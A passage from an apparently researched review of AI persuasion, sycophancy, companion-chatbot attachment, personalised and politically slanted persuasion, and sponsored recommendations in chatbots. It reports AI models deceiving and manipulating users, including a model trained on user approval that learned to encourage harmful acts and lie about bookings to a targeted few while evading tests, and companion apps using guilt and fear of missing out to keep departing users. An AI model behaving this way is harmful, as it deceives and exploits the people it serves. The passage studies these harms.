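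They ranked the models from most to least manipulative on each of the first five tasks and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.055 on average). The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, any single correlation is very uncertain, but the average over ten pairs of tasks should have been well above zero if some models were consistently more manipulative than others.

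The causes of manipulation also differed by task. Product quality mattered most in the sales task, because an honest seller of a defective product would lose the sale, while the penalty for lying mattered most in bargaining. A benchmark that varied only the model's instructions would not have detected either effect.

Akbulut and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a test without people cannot measure whether manipulation succeeds, because it succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Their results support this, since a simulated participant elicited more than twice as much manipulation as real people did. Developers can use a benchmark to check whether an update has made a model more likely to use misleading tactics, but not to predict how many customers will be deceived.

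### The harms researchers cannot test

Benchmarks have an advantage over experiments in that researchers can push a model much harder when no real person is exposed to the manipulation. Experiments must not cause participants serious harm. DeepMind's participants risked at most a few dollars. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. Shen and colleagues avoided self-harm, illegal acts and severe coercion, and acknowledge that their data may understate the effect of manipulation when more is at stake.

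Laboratory experiments may well underestimate the effect of manipulative tactics on people in a mental health crisis or those who have confided in the same chatbot for months, because short studies of screened volunteers do not represent them. It is less clear that the experiments underestimate the effect on high-stakes decisions by people in ordinary circumstances. Someone about to move their life savings may ask a relative or sleep on it, which people don't do over a $1 bonus in an experiment, so the laboratory results could be too high for such decisions.

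DeepMind is exploring how to ethically study higher-stakes conversations, including those about deeply held personal beliefs, according to King. It also plans to test audio, video and models that can take actions for the user. No ethics committee should let researchers test whether a chatbot can persuade someone to make ruinous decisions, so regulators who have to show significant harm, as under the European Union's ban, will need other evidence, such as conversation logs, complaints and the histories of people who were hurt.

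## Flattery, attachment and dependence

In the experiments on hidden goals, someone had told the model what to promote, but chatbots can also influence people without being told to. One way is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A man who asks whether he was right to ignore his sister's calls, and is told he was sensibly protecting himself, may become surer that he was right and less likely to call her. A chatbot that behaves like a friend can also make people want to come back to it, whatever the conversation is about.

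Randomised experiments show that flattery and friendliness both affect people. The effects are mostly small, and some depend heavily on the comparison the researchers used.

### How training can reward agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company post-trains the models in ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, and a set of reward signals scores them. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

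Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure her cold. Half of the model's answers agree with her and score 6 out of 10 on average, while the other half correct her and average 5. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) will then make agreement more common, at least at first, even if the best answer was a tactful correction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that the initial effect depends on the gap between the average scores.

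The initial push is proportional to the share of answers that agree, times the share that don't, times the gap. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If only one answer in ten agreed with her, it would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. The push would be smaller because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained a small open model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told others that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and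 behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the change. Because the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward it.

Human ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports tests of three families of open models at successive stages of training. The models agreed with users' opinions least before any post-training, but the stage that uses preference ratings added little or no sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three collections of human ratings, the answers people preferred were at most slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement. Its explanation is that users are often right, so raters have good reason to reward agreement, and a model may learn from this to agree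 in general.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were introduced together, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

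OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. The user trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured success partly by the same thumbs ratings that had probably helped cause it.

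By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem with GPT-4o. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's guidelines for its models had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems of personality as well as safety.

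### Advice that takes the user's side

The faulty update was an extreme case of a common tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

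Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows how far the sycophantic replies shifted ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones:

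| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, the most realistic of the three settings. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. These recipients of sycophantic replies also trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Labelling the reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

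These experiments had no neutral comparison, so the gap between the groups could mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more apologetic, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people tended to read them as mild approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, using a second model to remove any validating language. In one experiment, 1,099 people each discussed a conflict with a chatbot once. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of the earlier effect, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right.

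Ibrahim and colleagues did find changes over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. Afterwards, the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. But they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. To make flattery matter, the researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, so ordinary conversations might have less effect.

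### Decisions that moved the other way

If sycophantic advice generally pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, people who started on opposite sides should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned, then either chatted with an AI for up to four minutes or went straight to their decision.

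The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the two sides' choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite. A version told to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less but did not widen it.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users discount the flattery they expect but still learn from the accompanying information. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. The chatbot also improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer.

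Many of these decisions involved small sums or abstract puzzles, where a user has little pride at stake and a useful fact can settle the question. In a quarrel with a partner, the chatbot has only the user's account and can add less information of its own. That may be why sycophancy looks more harmful in the studies of personal advice, though no experiment has compared the two settings directly.

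Flattery is also more dangerous when it determines which evidence the user sees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule from examples of numbers. If the rule is "any rising numbers" and a user guesses "even numbers that rise by two", a chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 makes her more confident without telling her anything new, whereas 3, 7, 20 would show her that the guess was too narrow. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot behaved just like one instructed to supply confirming examples.

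Users do not seem to want unlimited flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Competition for users may therefore keep chatbots moderately sycophantic without making them steadily more so. In a comparison of 102 other models, Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy over time.

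### A month with a friendly chatbot

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a project by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that differed in how much they sought a relationship. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. Participants talked to their version about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

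The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. They set the strength of the behaviour by multiplying the pattern by a number from −1 to +1. Users' messages can override a written instruction more easily than they can override a steering vector.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking models more engaging than the formal ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and warmed to the formal ones. Each week, participants also rated their "separation distress", meaning how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sign of attachment rose over the month for everyone, but it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models and rose faster. Most of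 the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Overall, relationship-seeking models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones.

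The effect of friendliness on attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of 0.28, which is below the peak, so a further moderate increase could make users more attached.

### When attachment becomes dependence

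People miss good friends, so being sad to lose something is not in itself a sign of dependence. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. In a healthy friendship the two usually go together. The warning sign is wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that 23% of participants showed. About one more person showed it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 who also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

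That 23% covers participants in all groups, including those with the coldest chatbots, and reflects trends in their ratings over a month. It does not measure lost sleep, neglected friends or failed attempts to stop, so it does not show how many people became addicted. The comparison between models is also harder to interpret because people came to like the formal models more over time. The pattern requires liking to fall, so fewer users of those models could fit it, whatever happened to their attachment.

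Other researchers set stricter tests even for attachment. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), written for robots, proposes four signs of a real bond:

- It lasts beyond the first few weeks of novelty.
- The person seeks contact voluntarily.
- The person says that the relationship matters to them.
- The person shows distress at an actual interruption, not an imagined one.

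Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the AI on a schedule, so the study provides little evidence about voluntary contact, and four weeks is barely long enough for the novelty to wear off. Users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, are a closer example of voluntary, longer-term use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that some users reacted with something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay. These people had chosen the app and had really lost something, but such reports do not show how many users felt this way.

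### Keeping users who say goodbye

Replika is a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies that sell such chatbots often earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases when people stay longer. To examine what happens when users try to leave, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it chatted briefly with the companion and then said goodbye.

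Five of the apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and is run by a public benefit corporation, never did so. In three other sets of chat records, real users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

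To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 Americans talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot's reply varied at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes:

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them (fear of missing out) | 98 | 3.6 |
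| Pretends to grab their arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before they leave | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that they are leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it needs them and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the most successful reply. Anger led people to send more messages after all five, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt had no detectable role, perhaps because people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite.

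The experiment probably overstates how much of this is due to manipulation. The control reply closed the conversation, while the most successful one left it open, so an innocent question might also have kept people talking. The effect was also a matter of seconds, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether people came back the next day. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A company that judged these replies only by time spent in the app would overlook that risk, much as OpenAI's ratings did not reveal the harm from flattery.

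### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can also make people feel better. In an earlier study by De Freitas and others, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group.

This is good evidence of short-term relief, but weaker evidence of a lasting benefit. Loneliness fell over the week in the control group too, so the chatbot didn't cause some of the improvement. The analysis also left out anyone who missed a day, and people who found the chatbot unhelpful may have been more likely to drop out.

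Kirk and colleagues' longer study suggests that the relief does not build up. People's mood improved more right after a conversation with a relationship-seeking model than with a relationship-avoiding one, but the difference shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness and social connection, or in anxiety, depression and general wellbeing. People who had discussed personal matters were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Because the study mostly compared styles of chatbot, it cannot rule out that a lonely person is better off with an AI companion than with nobody to talk to.

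### What trials miss and case reports cannot prove

The worst outcomes that people attribute to chatbots do not appear in any of these experiments. Families have sued Character.AI and other companies after the deaths of young users, and journalists have described people whose chatbots encouraged their delusions. Such cases can show in detail what a chatbot told someone in a crisis, but people who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more, so the cases cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out the same weakness in surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to depression.

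The randomised studies can establish causes, but they would probably miss a rare, severe harm. Suppose that a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 participants would have 0.2 cases on average, while a service with 500 million users would have 50,000. Safeguards for trial participants make a crisis even less likely. The absence of severe harm in these trials is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do not cause it.

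An average effect also cannot show whether a chatbot treats a few people very differently from the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, which suggests that the mild effects are widespread. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained gave sound advice to most of its simulated users and harmful encouragement to the few who rewarded it. If a commercial chatbot did the same, a trial in the general population might find almost no harm, and the first evidence of it could be reports from the people affected.

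## Personal data, built-in opinions and advertising

Assistants such as ChatGPT can remember past conversations, so a company could use what someone has said about her job, faith or debts to choose the argument most likely to persuade her. A company could also slant the answers it gives all users in the same way, or let advertisers pay for favourable treatment. In most experiments, personal data adds little to a model's persuasiveness, although it has caused much of the worry. Slanted suggestions and answers shift opinions somewhat, often without the user noticing. Instructing a chatbot to promote sponsored products has a much larger effect on what people choose.

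### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Early experiments suggested that tailoring works. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had OpenAI's models write adverts for people with particular personalities. One iPhone advert was for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants said which of the two was more effective and took a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the extravert advert. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Matching worked about as well when people knew that an AI had tailored the adverts to personality.

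In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive. In ten-minute debates, 900 participants each faced either GPT-4 or another person. Half of these opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have the information. When GPT-4 didn't have it either, the odds were 22% higher, a difference within the margin of error.

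The 81% figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of facing a machine instead of a person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the effect of tailoring. The paper originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error in an *Author Correction* and found that it was not. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, which is consistent with tailoring having no effect or a large one.

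Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger test. They had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages for 8,587 Americans. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to up to nine of their own attributes, and some read one tailored to attributes they did not have. The table shows how far each type moved opinions, in percentage points, compared with no message:

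| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones, and giving GPT-4 more of a reader's attributes did not help. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument on an issue may be the same for nearly everyone, that GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe, or that its training may lead it to reduce those groups to stereotypes.

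Studies of tailoring can conflict because they use different baselines, as the NATO results show. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinions almost six times as far as messages tailored to the wrong attributes, but less far than a generic message. Without the generic message for comparison, tailoring would have looked very effective. The iPhone experiments had no generic advert. Participants compared an advert for people like themselves with one for their opposites, so their preference may partly reflect dislike of the mismatched advert. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals with the wrong personal details consistently did worst, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in one study but not in another.

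*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar problem in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. When Lin's team analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy, but they found no significant difference in a further experiment with an unpersonalised comparison group.

The kind of data may also matter. Teeny and Matz argue that demographic facts are too crude, and that personality or moral values would work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that these are the data campaigns have. They also point out that they measured changes in attitude. Several of the personality studies, including *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which used real Facebook adverts, instead asked people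 how persuasive a message seemed, and people can find an advert well suited to them without changing their minds.

Differences in format explain less. A conversation gives a model more chances to adapt than a fixed message does, but in the 2025 *Science* study, which used conversations, personal data still added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Together, the studies suggest that basic personal data adds little on average, though better data or better-chosen arguments might bring modest gains.

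Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues told an assistant based on GPT-5.4 to argue that experts had exaggerated the risks of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. Some versions explained each point through the user's job or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis. Either addition alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Using both was no more persuasive than using neither. In every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. The assistant announced that it would explain things based on the user's background, so subtler tailoring might work better.

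### Assistants that remember

An everyday assistant can accumulate much more than a few facts about someone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested what memory adds by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no memory, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey.

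Users felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful over the week, but personalisation made no difference to either. It also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first conversation, users of both personalised versions were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, perhaps because they found it presumptuous. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its effect on willingness must have come from the instruction to personalise.

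Memory may also have made the rate at which people revealed personal information to the chatbot rise faster, and led them to accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests. If the finding about personal information holds up, memory could help a company collect more data about its users even if it does not make the chatbot more persuasive.

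These chatbots gave advice and had no hidden goal. *MERIT* (2026) describes a sales agent that uses memory specifically to persuade. Over several years of conversations, it records what each customer discussed, how trusting and receptive they currently are, which strategies have worked on them and how they negotiate. It can then reuse what worked on a particular customer last year instead of guessing what works on a 50-year-old Democrat. None of the experiments above gave a model that kind of record, so their weak results do not show that persuasion based on one would fail.

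Memory can also change an assistant's political answers when nobody has asked it to persuade. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers varied with users' custom instructions and with the political leanings it could infer from remembered conversations. Someone who asks about climate policy may therefore get an answer that leans towards her own views, in addition to any slant the model shows to all users.

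### How a slant changes opinions without an argument

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that a slanted model can influence people while it helps them with something else. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text and was set to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side.

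Suppose a woman with mixed feelings types "Social media helps people". One assistant might suggest "stay close to distant relatives", and another "compare themselves with strangers". She can reject either, and neither is false. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but that the assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw. The woman would then write and think mostly about half of what she believes. News organisations similarly influence which issues the public considers important. The study offers a plausible explanation of how people can be influenced while using their own judgement, though it was not designed to prove that this process changes opinions.

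The effect extends to more divisive subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News' March 2026 article on the published version. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice the bias. Warning them about it before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

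A model's political bias can also influence its users. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar policies and a budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. Participants who used a biased model shifted their opinions and spending choices towards its bias, even when that bias went against their own party.

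In a newer test, a side experiment with 2,922 people, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an everyday assistant they had built. The assistant presented a more favourable view of social media to half of them and a balanced view to the rest. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect is small, but a popular assistant could have it on many people who asked about the subject.

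### Finding a slant and warning about it

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines covert political bias as uneven treatment of matching requests. The responses may differ in what the model engages with, what it emphasises or its tone. For example, a model might readily criticise one religion but respond to the same request about another with a refusal or a call for balance. Each reply could look reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare them to see the bias.

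Many audits have found that language models lean left, but *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that some of this apparent lean is sycophancy. If the questions seem to come from a liberal academic, a model may give the answers that such a person would like. The study collected 30,990 responses from six models and varied only the identity of the person asking. Auditors should therefore ask each question while posing as several kinds of user before concluding that a model has a fixed opinion.

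Telling users that a model is biased against their side can weaken its influence on them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model tried to correct political misconceptions. Without a warning, the model reduced agreement with a misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people told that it was biased against their party, the reduction was 0.86 or 0.93 points, depending on how strong the warning was. A warning that didn't say which side the bias favoured weakened the model's influence significantly less.

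The warnings about party bias may have worked where those about autocomplete failed because the tasks were different. People in a debate can resist an opponent they distrust, whereas people who accept a suggested phrase may feel that the thought was their own. No experiment has compared the two directly. The warnings about party bias also led people to learn less from a model that was correcting errors.

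### The companies that decide what models argue for

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. Users quickly noticed because the claims were out of place. The episode showed that a supplier can change a chatbot to put the same political message in front of a huge number of people at once. A supplier that only changed which arguments its chatbot presented first would attract much less attention.

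Suppliers also control what their models refuse to argue for. GPT-5.2 refuses to promote conspiracy theories, and few people would object to that, but a company could use the same control to help one side of a referendum and refuse to help the other. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that winning a contest of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most capable AI, so that a campaign with better access could beat one with a stronger case.

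Open models limit this power, because a campaign that one company turns away can download an open model and train it to be more persuasive. But open models do little for people who use a popular assistant every day, because those people would have to notice a slant before they thought of switching.

Commercial pressure offers some protection against covert persuasion. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had their assistant covertly argue against users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These users were slightly more likely than others to say it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11. But they trusted it just as much and used it about as often during the study. A company with few competitors might accept that drop in users' willingness to recommend or keep using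 its assistant.

Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the journal version of the study on warnings, notes that President Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". A supplier that wants government contracts has a reason to adjust its models' political leanings, whatever its own staff believe.

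Velez and colleagues argue that outside audits could catch covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor can send the same questions every week and look for a change. This works well for detecting a slant that everyone receives, such as Grok's, but would work less well if the slant depended on a user's history, since an auditor with a new account would never see it.

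### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its help pages. Users on the Free and Go plans may see them, but users on more expensive plans and those identified as under 18 do not. By August, the company had launched adverts in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google had already extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025.

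According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, an advert appears below ChatGPT's response, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture. The system chooses the advert based on the subject of the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, signals from her wider use of ChatGPT. Someone planning a camping trip might see an advert for tents, and her earlier chats could affect which one.

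OpenAI says adverts do not change ChatGPT's answers. It labels them as sponsored and separates them visually from the response (TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*). According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, adverts do not appear near chats about health, mental health or politics, and advertisers do not receive the conversations. Users can turn off personalisation or delete the data used for it.

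Under these rules, an advertiser can buy space next to the answer but cannot influence the answer. An experiment on what happens without that separation shows how much it matters.

### When the answer itself promotes the product

Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 Americans choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. They randomly made one in five books "sponsored", so these were no better than the rest on average. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The table gives the share who chose a sponsored book and the average accuracy of their answers, with people who noticed nothing scored as zero:

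| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

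The large increase came from instructing the model to persuade, and it was similar for all five models tested. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Only 22% of the people who faced open persuasion without labels said they had noticed any bias.

The chatbots wrote roughly 67 more words on each sponsored book than on the others, and often attached caveats to the others. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the model hedged about the other books or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the models used, so this is only an association. Still, it suggests that a rule against exaggerated praise would miss much of the steering, because a chatbot can promote one book by describing the others unenthusiastically.

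Labels did not clearly help. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a drop of roughly 12 points to a rise of one, so labels may have had a moderate effect. The researchers also recruited the labelled and unlabelled groups a few weeks apart. Still, most people chose a promoted book even after a warning that the chatbot would promote some. Similarly, the bank chatbot in the index-fund experiment lost no detectable influence when it disclosed its interest. Users can learn from a label that a product is sponsored, but not that the chatbot has played down everything else.

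The books were cheap and came from lists of readers' favourites, so choosing a sponsored one did people little harm. When people learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Shoppers may be more careful when choosing a laptop or a loan, but a real advertiser could match products to buyers, whereas the sponsored books were chosen at random.

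OpenAI's current advert format is closest to the groups in which sponsored books were only placed first, and people in those groups chose these books at close to the 20% rate expected by chance. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT selects adverts to fit the conversation. The format may also change. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI has suggested letting users ask questions about an advert before they buy. The model would then discuss the sponsor's product with the user, and the effect would depend heavily on whether it was instructed to inform or to sell.

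Users have at least one simple defence, which is to ask for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models that their operator had steered towards sponsored products, and found that this short request defeated the sponsored recommendations. A table may work because the model has to give the same details about every option, which makes it harder to neglect the alternatives. But users have to suspect a bias before they think of asking for a table, and most of the book buyers did not suspect one.

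## Reach and persistence outside the laboratory

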